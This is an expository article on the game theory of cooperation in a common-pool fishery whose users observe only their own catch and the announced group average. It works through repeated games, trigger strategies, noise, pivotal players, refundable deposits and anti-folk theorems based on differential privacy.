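# Cooperation in large groups when players see only their own state and the group average

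## The shared fishery and what each user can see

People who share a fishery, a pasture or an irrigation canal are usually better off if everyone holds back, but each does better still by taking more while the others hold back. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is usually used to work out when such a group can keep an agreement that nobody outside enforces. The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the problem long before game theory existed, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common because each easily knows the other's mind and sees that if he fails in his part, the immediate result is "the abandoning the whole project". A thousand people fail at the same task because they find it hard to agree on so complicated a plan and harder to carry it out, since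 each looks for an excuse to escape the trouble and expense.

Hume's remedy was government. He argued that magistrates have their own interest in seeing the work done and don't need to consult anyone else about the plan. A group without magistrates depends on what its members can observe and how they respond to it, and members of large groups often observe very little. Janssen (2013) points out in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons* that fishers who work a large territory cannot see what everyone else is taking, and that a boat fishing alone on the open sea returns with a catch but little evidence of how the crew fished. But these fishers may well have a figure for the whole group, such as total landings or an estimate of the stock.

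Suppose that each user knows only his own state (his catch, his effort or his plot) and the group average, which is the mean of all users' actions or states, announced to everyone without names. The question is what enforcing restraint requires under this information, how that requirement grows with the number of users, and whether announcing the average is enough to sustain a shared resource. The Nobel Prize press release on the game theorist Robert Aumann's 2005 award in economics lists two features of this setting, many participants and actions that others cannot clearly observe, among the conditions that make cooperation harder.

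### A fishery with N users

A fishery is a common-pool resource. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) defines such resources by two properties: it is difficult to keep people from using them, and whatever one user takes is no longer there for the others. Forests, lakes and groundwater basins also qualify. A weather forecast does not, because one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else.

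Suppose N fishers work the same ground. Each season, every fisher either restrains, which means keeping to the agreed catch, or overfishes. His payoff is the fraction of all N fishers who restrain, minus 0.4 if he restrains, for the income he gives up. The rule comes from *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), which leaves the cost of cooperating as a constant that does not depend on N. The value 0.4 makes the arithmetic easy.

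If everyone restrains, each fisher earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If nobody does, each earns 0. Suppose one fisher commits a breach, meaning he departs from the agreed restraint. He saves 0.4, but the fraction of fishers who restrain falls by 1/N, so his net gain is 0.4 − 1/N. He gains this amount however many of the others restrain, so his incentive to breach doesn't depend on what he believes about them. With 1,000 fishers, he gains 0.399 and each of the other 999 loses 0.001. Their combined loss is 0.999, about two and a half times his gain.

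| Fishers (N) | Gain to one fisher from overfishing | Loss to all the others together | Fall in the share who restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 50 percentage points |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 33 points |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 10 points |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 1 point |
| 1,000 | 0.399 | 0.999 | 0.1 point |

With two fishers there is no dilemma, because an overfisher bears half the damage and ends up worse off. The dilemma starts with three. Beyond about a hundred fishers, the temptation to overfish hardly changes, but the effect of one breach on the group average keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/N.

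The example simplifies a real fishery by starting every season afresh, which leaves only the conflict of interest. A real stock shrinks when people overfish it and takes time to recover.

### Playing season after season

Myopic play means doing what is best in the current round alone. In the fishery, with three or more users, it leads everyone to overfish and earn 0. The users may be able to avoid this because they will meet again next season. This makes the fishery a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice each round and can base what they do now on what happened earlier.

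The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a fisher values an income of 1 next season at 0.9 today, and the same income the season after that at 0.81. An income of 1 every season forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1−δ), which is 10 at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99. This quantity measures patience in rounds.

The public signal is what all players observe after a round and can base their future play on. In the fishery, it is the announced average. A trigger strategy is a rule to cooperate until the public signal crosses some threshold and then to punish.

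*Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper to their Nobel Prize, considers N firms that sell the same product at the same constant cost. All charge the monopoly price until one undercuts it, and from then on all sell at cost and earn no profit. A firm that keeps to the arrangement gets 1/N of the industry's profit in every round, worth 1/N × 1/(1−δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. A firm that undercuts takes almost the whole profit once. Keeping to the arrangement therefore pays only if δ is at least 1 − 1/N, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.9 for ten and 0.999 for a thousand.

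Having more firms makes cooperation harder in that market, even though every price is visible. A cheat captures the whole market, which is worth more relative to one firm's share when there are more firms. In the fishery, an overfisher always gains less than 0.4 and stands to lose 0.6 a season, however many others there are. If large numbers cause serious trouble in the fishery, the cause must therefore be something else, and information is the obvious candidate.

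In the 1950s several game theorists suspected that rational players could cooperate if a game went on long enough. The idea had no clear author, so the results that confirmed it became known as "folk theorems". Aumann proved a general version in 1959 for players who care about their long-run average payoff. They can sustain any combination of payoffs that they can produce, as long as each player gets at least what he could secure if all the others turned against him. Friedman showed in 1971 that players who discount the future can also sustain outcomes better for everyone than one-shot play, if they are patient enough. In the fishery the payoff each fisher can secure is 0, because a fisher who always overfishes never gets less. Patient fishers can therefore sustain 0.6 each. They can also sustain many other outcomes, including permanent overfishing by everyone, so a group may fail to cooperate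 even though cooperation is possible.

Sugaya and Wolitzky observe that the standard analysis lets δ approach 1 while holding everything else fixed, including the number of players. It therefore does not settle whether a thousand fishers with a δ of 0.99 are "patient enough". Anti-folk theorems, such as the one in Pai, Roth and Ullman's *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014), give conditions under which repeated play in a large group becomes roughly myopic.

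### Subtracting one's own catch

Economists have studied a similar information structure for decades. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel that polices itself while demand for its product fluctuates. Each firm's output is private, but everyone sees the market price, which corresponds to the group average. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) call this the classical setting.

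A fisher who hears the average also knows what he did himself, so he can work out how many of the others restrained. He multiplies the announced share by N to get the total number who restrained, then subtracts himself if he was one of them. With two fishers, this tells each exactly what the other did, which puts them in the position of Hume's neighbours. For example, if the share is one half and one fisher restrained, his partner overfished.

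The method already falls short with three fishers. If the share who restrained is two thirds, a fisher who restrained can infer that one of the other two overfished, but not which one. With 1,000 fishers and a share of 99.9%, everyone knows that exactly one person overfished, but only the culprit knows who it was, and each of the others has 999 suspects.

However, if the exact average shows that 100% of fishers restrained, everyone knows what each fisher did. Once one fisher overfishes, the average no longer identifies who did, just when that information would be useful. Ten fishers can restrain or overfish in 1,024 different combinations, but the average can take only 11 values.

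The fishers could not identify who overfished by asking everyone, because that person has every reason to say he restrained himself. If all thousand claimed restraint and the group average was 99.9%, the fishers would know that somebody had lied but not who.

### Slips and survey errors

So far, every fisher has done what he intends and the announced share has equaled the true share, so any figure below 100% has meant a deliberate breach. Real averages are noisier because fishers can fail to do what they intend, and the announced share can differ from the true one.

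Under player-level noise, each player's result sometimes differs at random from what he intended, independently of the other players. Suppose this happens to each fisher with probability 10%. Someone who means to restrain then overfishes in about one season in ten, perhaps because a net fills faster than he expected or the wind carries him into closed water, and someone who means to overfish ends up with a restrained catch equally often. The announced average still counts catches correctly, and subtraction still gives the right number of overfishers, but catches no longer reliably show what fishers intended. If 1,000 fishers all mean to restrain, about 100 will overfish in an ordinary season, and the announced share of restrained catches will be about 90%.

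The payoffs also change slightly. If everyone intends to restrain, each fisher expects 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.54 a season, and if everyone intends to overfish, each expects 0.06. A fisher who switches his intention from restraint to overfishing lowers his chance of actually restraining from 90% to 10%, so he gains an average of 0.8 × (0.4 − 1/N), or just under 0.32 in a large group.

Measurement noise is error in the announced average. Every fisher may have done what he intended, but the survey behind the figure is off, say by up to two percentage points in either direction. With two fishers this is harmless, because one breach moves the true share by 50 points. With 1,000 fishers, an announced share of 98% is consistent with both perfect compliance and 40 breaches, and a fisher can't tell which by subtracting his own tenth of a point. Sugaya and Wolitzky model a market price this way, as depending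 on the industry's total output plus a random disturbance whose size stays the same as more firms join.

Measurement noise requires the extra assumption that a fisher's payoff includes benefits he does not observe separately at the time. Otherwise, he could calculate the true share from his full payoff at the end of the season and ignore the survey.

### Noticing, naming and penalising

To enforce the agreement, the group has to notice a breach, identify who committed it, and make the penalty fall on that person. Hume's neighbours can do all three after a single observation. If one has dug his half and the meadow is still wet, he knows the other has not dug. If he then stops work, the only other person who suffers is the one who failed to dig.

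In a fishery of 1,000 with an exact average, a breach is no harder to notice than before, but the average alone doesn't show who committed it. Because the fishers can't identify the culprit, they can only punish everyone. If they all respond to a breach by overfishing, the culprit loses 0.6 a season, and so does each of the 999 who kept the agreement.

Targeted punishment, which falls on a named player because of evidence about that player, requires knowing who he is and having a way to penalize him, such as a fine or the seizure of his nets. It can also work where fishers control only their own catches, although it is harder to see how, since one man's overfishing lowers everybody else's payoff by the same 1/N. Suppose the 1,000 fishers require a known culprit to restrain his catch every season and let each of the others overfish in one season out of five, taking turns. The culprit's payoff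 then averages about 0.40 a season and the others' about 0.48. Sugaya and Wolitzky use a scheme of this sort, in which favoured players contribute less often and disfavoured ones always contribute, to show that a group can treat its members differently even when the game is the same for all of them. The culprit still needs a reason to complete his punishment, such as the prospect of a longer one.

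A group can also identify who overfished without knowing the total. Under random auditing, an inspector checks each boat with a fixed probability every season. If the probability is 1%, he boards about ten of the 1,000 boats and learns nothing about the rest. But when he finds that a boat has overfished, he knows whose it is, and the penalty can go to that fisher alone.

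## Catching a breach when the average is exact

In theory, an exact average is enough to enforce restraint among any number of fishers. If one of 1,000 overfishes, everyone sees the announced share fall from 100% to 99.9%. The fishers can therefore agree on a trigger strategy in which each restrains as long as every announced share has been 100%, and overfishes forever once one is lower. The threat is believable because a fisher who expects everyone else to overfish does best by overfishing too.

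A fisher who keeps the agreement earns 0.6 every season, worth 0.6/(1−δ) in total. If he overfishes while the others restrain, he earns 1 − 1/N once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement pays if

0.6/(1−δ) ≥ 1 − 1/N, or equivalently 1 − δ ≤ 0.6/(1 − 1/N).

With ten fishers, δ must be at least about 0.33. With 1,000, it must be at least about 0.40, and 0.4 is enough for a group of any size. These thresholds are far lower than the 0.999 that a cartel of a thousand firms needed.

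The punishment can be temporary. Suppose the fishers overfish for one season after a breach and then go back to cooperating. The culprit gains 0.4 − 1/N in the season of the breach and loses 0.6 in the next, so the threat works if δ is at least (0.4 − 1/N)/0.6.

| Fishers (N) | Lowest δ if punishment is permanent | Lowest δ if punishment lasts one season |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
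| 100 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The punishment would hurt 999 people who kept the agreement, but as long as the average is exact and everyone responds to the threat, nobody breaches and the punishment never happens.

### A single yes-or-no signal

The average of 1,000 fishers can take 1,001 values, but a public signal with two values could be enough to sustain their cooperation. In an example that opens their paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky give the players a signal that is 0 if everyone cooperated and 1 if anyone defected. When all the others cooperate, each player is pivotal, meaning that his own action decides whether the punishment starts. One such signal per round can therefore support cooperation in a group of any size, with the same discount factor. In the fishery, a δ of 0.4 is enough for every N.

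The example depends on the signal staying at 0 when everyone means to cooperate. If each of the 1,000 fishers accidentally defected in one season out of ten, the signal would be 1 almost every season, whatever any one of them did.

### A stock that shrinks and regrows

Real fish stocks carry the effects of a breach into the next season, which gives users another way to notice one. Laukkanen (2000) points out in *Cooperative and Non-Cooperative Harvesting in a Stochastic Sequential Fishery* that if recruitment (the supply of young fish) follows a fixed rule, fleets can check compliance from the size of the stock when the season opens. They know how many fish they agreed to leave and how fast those fish multiply, so if the stock is smaller than it should be, somebody took too much.

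Tarui, Mason and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperation in the commons with unobservable actions*, modelled a renewable resource whose users cannot see one another's harvests. The users can base punishment only on what they see, such as the stock and their own harvest. If the stock is lower than expected, any punishment has to fall on everyone.

Tarui and colleagues propose a strategy of harsh punishment followed by forgiveness. They require it to be a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each user would want to follow it after any history, including one in which somebody has cheated. Among the punishments that meet this requirement, they look for the one that leaves users worst off. A user weighs the gain from cheating against the loss from being punished instead of cooperating, so the worst credible punishment supports cooperation under the widest range of conditions.

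Mason, Polasky and Tarui (2016), in *Cooperation on Climate-Change Mitigation*, note that someone who shares a commons can always opt out and take whatever he would earn without it. This limits how bad a credible punishment can be. If he would earn zero, no threat can hold him below zero. In the running example, permanent overfishing already leaves everyone with exactly zero, so no harsher threat could lower the 0.4 threshold. With a living stock, unrestrained fishers usually still make some profit from each season's regrowth, so a group that wants to hold a cheat to zero has to do something worse than fish without restraint.

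Polasky, Tarui and colleagues (2006), in *Cooperation in the commons*, found such a punishment in an earlier version of the model, with observable harvests. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Fish cost more to catch as they become scarcer, and below a break-even stock each fish costs more to catch than it sells for. The punishment makes the cheat keep harvesting below that stock, at a loss that exactly cancels the profits he will make after the group forgives him.

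For example, suppose cooperation gives each player a payoff of 0.6 a season and δ is 0.9, so cooperation from next season onwards is worth 5.4 today. If the cheat loses 5.4 in a one-season punishment and cooperation then resumes, his total is zero. If he refuses the punishment, he gets zero this season and the punishment starts again next season. He gains nothing by refusing, so he accepts it.

The group can aim its punishment at the cheat only in the version of the model where harvests are visible, but both papers find conditions under which cooperation holds even when harvests are hidden. This fits the calculation for the simple fishery, where the group can deter cheating even if it can't identify the cheat, as long as the stock reveals every breach. Tarui and colleagues add that harsh punishment followed by forgiveness is consistent with how people behave in experiments and in case studies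 of shared resources.

In both papers, whether the strategy works depends on the discount rate, the growth rate of the resource, the price of the harvest and the number of users. Salizzoni and colleagues summarise the 2006 result as requiring patient users and a group that is small relative to the growth rate. So group size matters in this model even though every harvest is visible, which seems to contradict the threshold of 0.4 for a fishery of any size.

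The difference lies in how much one cheat can take. Suppose the agreed catch earns the whole group 1 a season, split equally, and a single cheat could fish the stock down to its break-even level for a one-time profit of 2. With n users, cooperating is worth 1/n × 1/(1−δ) to each, so cooperation requires δ to be at least 1 − 1/(2n). That is 0.95 for ten users and 0.9995 for a thousand. If each boat can at most double its own share, cheating earns at most 2/n, and a δ of 0.5 is enough for any n. The optimistic result for large groups holds only if something, such as boat size, limits what one user can take.

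The same reasoning helps explain the effect of the growth rate. A fast-growing stock yields a larger sustainable catch relative to what a cheat could take at once, so the users have more to lose. A higher price makes the future catch more valuable, but it also makes the last scarce fish worth catching, so a cheat can profitably take more of the stock.

Patience doesn't always help when the stock changes over time. In a climate model where countries can see one another's emissions, Mason and colleagues found that a two-part punishment could fail if the discount factor was either too high or too low.

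### Deposits when the end is in sight

All of this assumes that the users never know which season will be their last. If the fishing licences expire on a known date, everyone overfishes in the last season because there is no future cooperation to lose. In the season before, the threat to overfish next time deters no one, since everyone will overfish then anyway. The same reasoning applies to each earlier season, so cooperation never starts.

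Salizzoni and colleagues propose refundable deposits to get around this. After each round, every player can deposit a sum with a neutral intermediary, who returns it when the game ends unless the player has broken the agreement. In the fishery with 1,000 users, a δ of 0.9 and only two seasons left, one deposit of 0.4 after the first season is enough. In the last season, a fisher who restrains himself earns 0.6 and gets his 0.4 back, for a total of 1, while one who overfishes earns 0.999 and loses the deposit. In the first season, overfishing also earns him 0.999 but ends the cooperation, while restraining himself and paying the deposit is worth 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. The deposit costs him only 0.04, because he loses the use of 0.4 for just one season.

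Players can sustain some patterns of play in an endless game by threatening to return to one-shot play. Salizzoni and colleagues show that deposits can sustain any such pattern in a long enough finite game, provided that the threat deters players with some margin to spare. Small deposits every round cost a player at most a fixed amount in present value, however long the game lasts, while the sum he stands to lose keeps growing. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the sum at stake at the end must be at least as large as the gain from cheating in the last round. For many standard versions of that game, two or three rounds are enough.

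Salizzoni and colleagues also apply the idea to a shared fishery with a changing stock, based on the 2006 model. Users pay a constant deposit each season while they cooperate. After a deviation, they forfeit the accumulated deposits and go back to harvesting without regard for the future stock. The argument requires a limit on what anyone can gain by cheating once, and the size of the stock sets that limit. The researchers present this as a sign that deposits can work in dynamic games, but they leave a general theorem as a conjecture.

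As defined, the scheme requires the intermediary to observe every player's action and identify the first to deviate, who alone loses his deposit. The intermediary can't get this information from the group average.

An intermediary who saw only an exact average could instead keep everyone's deposit whenever the share fell below 100%. In the two-season fishery, each fisher would still get 1 for restraining and 0.999 for overfishing, so the threat would deter him just as well, even though the intermediary couldn't tell who had overfished. But if one fisher did overfish in the last season, the other 999 would lose about 400 in total. A fisher who expected someone else to overfish would also count his deposit as lost already, so it would no longer deter him. Under the original rule, he can't lose his deposit because of someone else's breach.

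Identifying the player who cheated also allows a milder response. In a public goods game with eight players, Salizzoni and colleagues let some of the others keep cooperating after a breach, with further deposits to hold them to it. Cooperation then doesn't collapse completely, but the cheater still benefits from their contributions, so the deposits have to be larger. Salizzoni and colleagues leave noisy monitoring, where a bad signal may not mean that anyone cheated, to future work.

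### When the stock falls without a breach

The average is enough only if everyone knows what counts as a breach and expects the others to respond to it. Among 1,000 fishers, one newcomer who hasn't heard of the rule can set off the punishment for all of them.

The group must also be willing to carry out a punishment that harms its own members. With 1,000 fishers, a single season of punishment harms those who kept the agreement 600 times as much as the breach did. They would all do better to overlook the breach, and a fisher who expects them to do so has no reason to fear the threat. Mason and colleagues criticise permanent punishments on this ground, because countries that have started one could do far better by restarting their agreement. Under their own scheme, the punishment lasts a limited time and requires the offending country to cut its emissions while the others expand theirs. A fishery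 can also keep its punishment short, but if it can't identify the culprit, the punishment will still harm the fishers who carry it out.

Exact measurement is the assumption that most clearly fails for real fish stocks. Fish and wildlife populations often fluctuate unpredictably, and fisheries have severe measurement problems (Johannesen, 2009). A low stock estimate may then mean that people took too much, that few young fish survived or that the survey was wrong.

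Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters argued in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (1993) that people inevitably overexploit resources, often to the point of collapse. One reason they give is that large natural variability masks the effects of overexploitation, so nobody can detect it until it is severe and often irreversible. A few more years of data may not settle whether a stock is being overfished either. Thorson (2014) writes that the number of young fish entering a stock often runs in streaks, with several good or bad years in a row. A run of bad years can look just like steady overfishing.

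Uncertainty also gives people a reason not to act. According to *Incorporating Uncertainty into Fishery Models*, managers and politicians who received a range of estimates frequently set quotas from the risky end. A trigger strategy needs one number that everyone accepts as the signal to punish, but a range lets each person pick the number that suits them.

Laukkanen worked out how much natural variation a fishing agreement can survive, using data on salmon in the northern Baltic. An offshore fleet fishes first, and an inshore fleet then catches the salmon that return to spawn. The inshore fleet can see what the offshore fleet left, but the offshore fleet sees only next year's stock, which also varies by chance. In the model, both fleets fish without restraint for a fixed number of years whenever the stock falls below a trigger level.

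The agreement held when recruitment varied by up to 20% or 50% either way. In the 50% case, the chance of starting a punishment in any year was below 0.4%, and the best length of punishment was between 2 and 11 years. At 60% and 80%, no agreement was possible, because the inshore fleet does best to leave few fish to spawn when recruitment varies that much, and the offshore fleet is then better off cheating too.

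These limits are probably generous, because the model has two advantages that a fishery of a thousand boats would lack. A constant supply of hatchery fish steadies the stock, and only a tenth of the salmon are wild fish that reproduce. There are also only two fleets, so if a poor stock isn't bad luck, the offshore fleet knows the other fleet caused it.

Laukkanen's agreement also requires the fleets to punish when they know that nobody has cheated. Because the inshore fleet does best by cooperating, the offshore fleet can conclude that a low stock was bad luck. It has to punish anyway, since otherwise the inshore fleet would have no reason to limit its catch. Laukkanen acknowledges that the two could renegotiate and skip the punishment, which would remove the reason to cooperate.

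Measuring the spawning stock directly solves the problem in the model, because it reveals what the inshore fleet left behind. The fleets can then reach an agreement however much recruitment varies, but only if the weights given to their interests fall within a narrow range. The inshore fleet would rather the stock went unmeasured, because while its catch is hidden, the agreement has to include a reason for it to restrain itself. In the 50% case, it then earns roughly ten to fourteen times what it would without cooperation.

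## How little one player moves a noisy average

In Laukkanen's Baltic model, a single fleet could ruin a year's spawning, so its breaches could be detectable despite a good deal of natural variation. One boat among a thousand has far less effect on the stock. This small effect doesn't matter if the average is exact, but if the average is noisy, the threat of punishment deters a fisher only to the extent that his own conduct changes the chance of punishment.

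Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, call this change in probability a player's influence. A player is α-pivotal if his influence exceeds α.

### The chance of deciding the count

Suppose each fisher slips with probability 10%, the count of restrained catches is exact, and the group punishes whenever the count falls below k. One fisher's catch then decides the outcome only if exactly k − 1 of the other N − 1 fishers bring in restrained catches. If more do, the group passes without him. If fewer do, it fails whatever he does. When everyone means to restrain, the probability of exactly k − 1 is

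C(N−1, k−1) × 0.9^(k−1) × 0.1^(N−k),

where C(N−1, k−1) is the number of ways to pick k − 1 fishers from N − 1. With ten fishers and a threshold of nine, this is 9 × 0.9^8 × 0.1, or 38.7%, and no other threshold gives more. In a group of any size, the best threshold for this purpose lies at about the expected count, 0.9N.

Because of the slips, a fisher's influence is only 0.8 times the chance that his catch is decisive.

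| Fishers (N) | Chance that one catch is decisive | Influence of one fisher | Gain from overfishing once | Most he can expect to lose later (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.7% | 31.0% | 0.24 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 13.2% | 10.5% | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 4.2% | 3.4% | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.32 | 0.05 |

The last column multiplies his influence by 4.32, the present value of losing cooperation forever from next season (0.54 − 0.06 = 0.48 a season, times 9). That figure overstates what he has to lose, because a large group with this threshold would fail in nearly half of all seasons even if everyone meant to show restraint. Despite the overstatement, the expected loss with 1,000 fishers is less than half the gain. A more lenient threshold would cause fewer false alarms but also make each catch less likely to be decisive.

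The chance of being decisive falls in proportion to 1/√N because the count spreads out as the group grows. Its standard deviation is 0.3√N, which is 3 for 100 fishers and 30 for 10,000. With 10,000 fishers, the count usually lands between 8,940 and 9,060, and no single value has a probability much above 1%. For large N, the best possible chance is about 1.33/√N.

### Why majority rule is the best case

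Even a rule that makes every catch decisive can leave each fisher with practically no influence over whether the group punishes. Suppose the group punishes whenever the number of overfished catches is odd. Changing any one catch then always changes the outcome. But with 100 fishers, the number is odd about half the time whether or not a given fisher means to overfish, so his overfishing is as likely to prevent the punishment as to cause it.

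Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky proved that no rule can avoid this. Influence is greatest when all players' signals have the same distribution and a simple majority decides the outcome, so no other rule can produce more pivotal players than majority rule.

The fishery shows why. Call a season a pass if the group doesn't punish. Take each fisher's effect on the chance of a pass, comparing a restrained catch with an overfished one, and add these effects up over all N fishers. The sum equals the average value of

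(count − 0.9N) / 0.09,

with failed seasons entered as zero. Passing the group when the count is below 0.9N subtracts from the sum, and failing it when the count is above 0.9N throws away something positive. The sum is therefore largest if the group passes exactly when the count is above its expected value. When both outcomes are equally likely for each player, the expected count is N/2, and this rule is majority rule. In the fishery the largest possible sum is about 1.33√N, or 1.33/√N per fisher, so the figures in the table are already the best that any rule could achieve on average. Grading the penalty by the size of the shortfall doesn't help either, because a partial penalty only mixes passing with failing.

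The number of α-pivotal players therefore has a ceiling that doesn't depend on N. In the fishery, at most about 175 people can each shift the outcome by ten percentage points with their catch, whether the group has 200 members or 200,000. *The Player's Effect* (2008) gives a voting example that reaches such a ceiling. Each of n people turns up with probability p and is equally likely to vote either way. One voter is then decisive with probability roughly 1/√(pn), so about 1/(pα²) people can each be decisive with probability α.

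A rule can still concentrate influence on a few people. If the group looked only at the catches of 100 named boats, each of those 100 fishers would have as much influence as a member of a small group, and everyone else would have none. A group that sees only the average can't use such a rule, because it doesn't know which catches came from which boats.

### Errors in the average and errors in the total

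Measurement noise can reduce one fisher's influence faster than slips do, or not at all, depending on how the error scales with group size. Suppose nobody slips, but the announced share is off by up to two percentage points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. One breach lowers the true share by 1/N. The announced share falls within a band four points wide, so the breach changes the chance that it lands below a given threshold by at most (1/N)/0.04, or 25/N.

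Now suppose the survey counts restrained catches and is off by up to five, however many fishers there are. One breach lowers the total by one, and the announced total falls within a band ten catches wide, so one fisher's influence is 10% in a group of any size.

| Fishers (N) | Influence if the average is off by up to 2 points | Influence if the total is off by up to 5 catches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10% |
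| 100 | 25% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.25% | 10% |

Whether a large fishery can keep its agreement depends on whether the error is fixed in the total or in the average. Suppose everyone overfishes forever once the announced figure is too low for error alone to explain. The punishment then never starts if everyone complies. At δ = 0.9, cooperation from next season onwards is worth 5.4 today. With a fixed error in the total, a fisher who overfishes expects to lose 10% of that, or 0.54, and gains less than 0.4, so the threat works for any number of fishers. With a fixed error in the average, he expects to lose 135/N, which is too little to deter him once there are more than 340 fishers.

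Slips fall between these two cases. They add an error to the total that grows like √N, so one fisher's influence shrinks like 1/√N. If several kinds of noise are present, the one whose error grows fastest determines how fast that influence shrinks. So if the fishers slip, the influence shrinks like 1/√N even when the harbour office counts every fish correctly.

In *When Are Agents Negligible?*, Levine and Pesendorfer (1995) state the general condition. A model with finitely many players can have radically different equilibria from one with a continuum of players, in which no individual has any weight. This paradox disappears if players observe one another's actions with noise and the aggregate noise doesn't vanish too quickly as the group grows. A fixed error in the total, for example, vanishes too quickly. The resulting error in the average shrinks like 1/N, as fast as one player's effect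 does, so that effect never becomes small relative to the noise.

Few natural resources are likely to have this advantage. If scientists estimate a stock by trawling sample plots and scaling up to the whole fishing ground, a 5% error in the samples becomes a 5% error in the stock, however large the stock is. Natural variation in recruitment is also usually proportional, as in the Baltic model. A fixed error in the total is more plausible where people count units at one point, such as crates at a single landing pier or gate openings on a canal, though even there more users probably mean more clerks and more miscounts.

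The market price in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model behaves like a noisy average, though it can look like a total with fixed noise. They keep total output within a fixed range as firms join, so each firm's part of the total has to shrink.

### What the anti-folk theorems assume

In *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, Green (1982) asked whether firms in a large market could sustain the kind of collusion that the economist George Stigler had described. Green concluded that they could not unless they had extraordinarily precise information, because they would otherwise not be visible enough to one another. One of Green's two models enlarges a market by adding copies of it, so that the ratio of firms to consumers stays constant. The market doesn't become more crowded as it grows, and a firm that doubles its output moves the price less and less.

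Green's 1980 result assumes that players care only about their own action and an anonymous aggregate, meaning one that doesn't depend on who did what. It also assumes that they all see the same signal and use trigger strategies, and that the signal is continuous, meaning that a small change in the distribution of actions makes only a small change in the probabilities of what players see. An exact average isn't continuous in this sense, because a single breach is certain to change it. Sabourian (1990) kept the anonymous aggregate and the continuity but dropped the restriction to trigger strategies, and showed that long-lived players behave myopically in any equilibrium of such games.

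Players in a large group can have negligible influence even when they are not anonymous and a response could be aimed at one of them. Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998) show this in *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, using a model in which one large player observes each of many small players separately, but with noise. As the number of small players grows, the equilibria approach those of a game in which no small player has any influence, provided that the large player has a bounded number of actions.

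In the fishery, the large player could be an authority that receives a noisy report on every boat but can only open or close the season. The reports affect the fishers only through that yes-or-no decision, however detailed they are, and the ceiling on pivotal players applies to that decision. An authority that could fine each boat separately would have at least 2^N possible responses, and the theorem wouldn't cover it.

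*Large Non-Anonymous Repeated Games* (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, 1998) extends Sabourian's conclusion to aggregates that depend on who did what, and to players who respond to signals about particular others. It also gives a simpler proof of the earlier results, based on the limit on how many pivotal players a game can have. A player who isn't pivotal doesn't have to worry about how the group will respond to him, so he chooses the action with the highest immediate payoff.

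Iijima and Oyama (2025), in *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics*, studied a public-goods game with the same payoffs as the fishery. People leave the population at random, and each newcomer makes one irreversible choice after learning what share of the others contribute. If newcomers see this share exactly, contribution can survive however large the population is. Each newcomer contributes only if everyone else does, and this is in his interest if the cost is below 1/(2 + r), where r is his discount rate relative to an exit rate of one. With the fishery's cost of 0.4, r must be below 0.5. If newcomers see the share with continuous noise, nobody contributes in any equilibrium once the population is large enough.

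### Privacy as a measure of one player's weight

These theorems describe what happens as N grows without limit, but they don't show whether a group of 500 is already too large. Pai, Roth and Ullman quantify the result in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*. They use differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006 as a standard for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. A statistic that meets this standard also reveals little about whether any one player has committed a breach.

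A public signal is (ε, γ)-differentially private if, for every player, for any fixed actions of the others and for every set E of possible signals,

P(E if he restrains) ≤ e^ε × P(E if he overfishes) + γ,

and the same holds with the two actions exchanged. The number ε limits the proportional change that one player can make to the probability of any event, and γ allows a further absolute change. If both are zero, the signal reveals nothing about him. Green's and Sabourian's papers used a measure that corresponds to setting ε to zero.

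The noisy average in the fishery is (0, 25/N)-differentially private if its error is uniformly distributed within two points either way, because one fisher can then change the probability of any event by at most 25/N. If the error is normally distributed with a fixed standard deviation, ε + γ shrinks in proportion to √(log N)/N, which is only slightly slower than 1/N. A report based on k randomly chosen boats out of N is also (0, k/N)-differentially private, because it includes any given boat with probability k/N.

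In lecture notes on the result, Roth (2014), in *Using Differential Privacy to Analyze the Equilibria of Repeated Games*, explains why such a signal leads to myopic play. Only the fear of punishment keeps a player from doing what pays best today, and others can punish only what they can detect. To turn this into a bound, suppose that every player's payoff lies between 0 and 1 each round. His whole future from the next round onwards is then worth between 0 and δ/(1−δ) today. If his action can change the probabilities of the signal only by an amount governed by ε and γ, it can lower his expected future payoff by at most

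η = δ/(1−δ) × (ε + γ).

In equilibrium, no player can gain more today by deviating than he expects to lose later, which is at most η. So in every round, each player's action comes within η of maximizing his current payoff. The argument holds for any form of punishment, including price wars, graded penalties and schemes that treat members differently.

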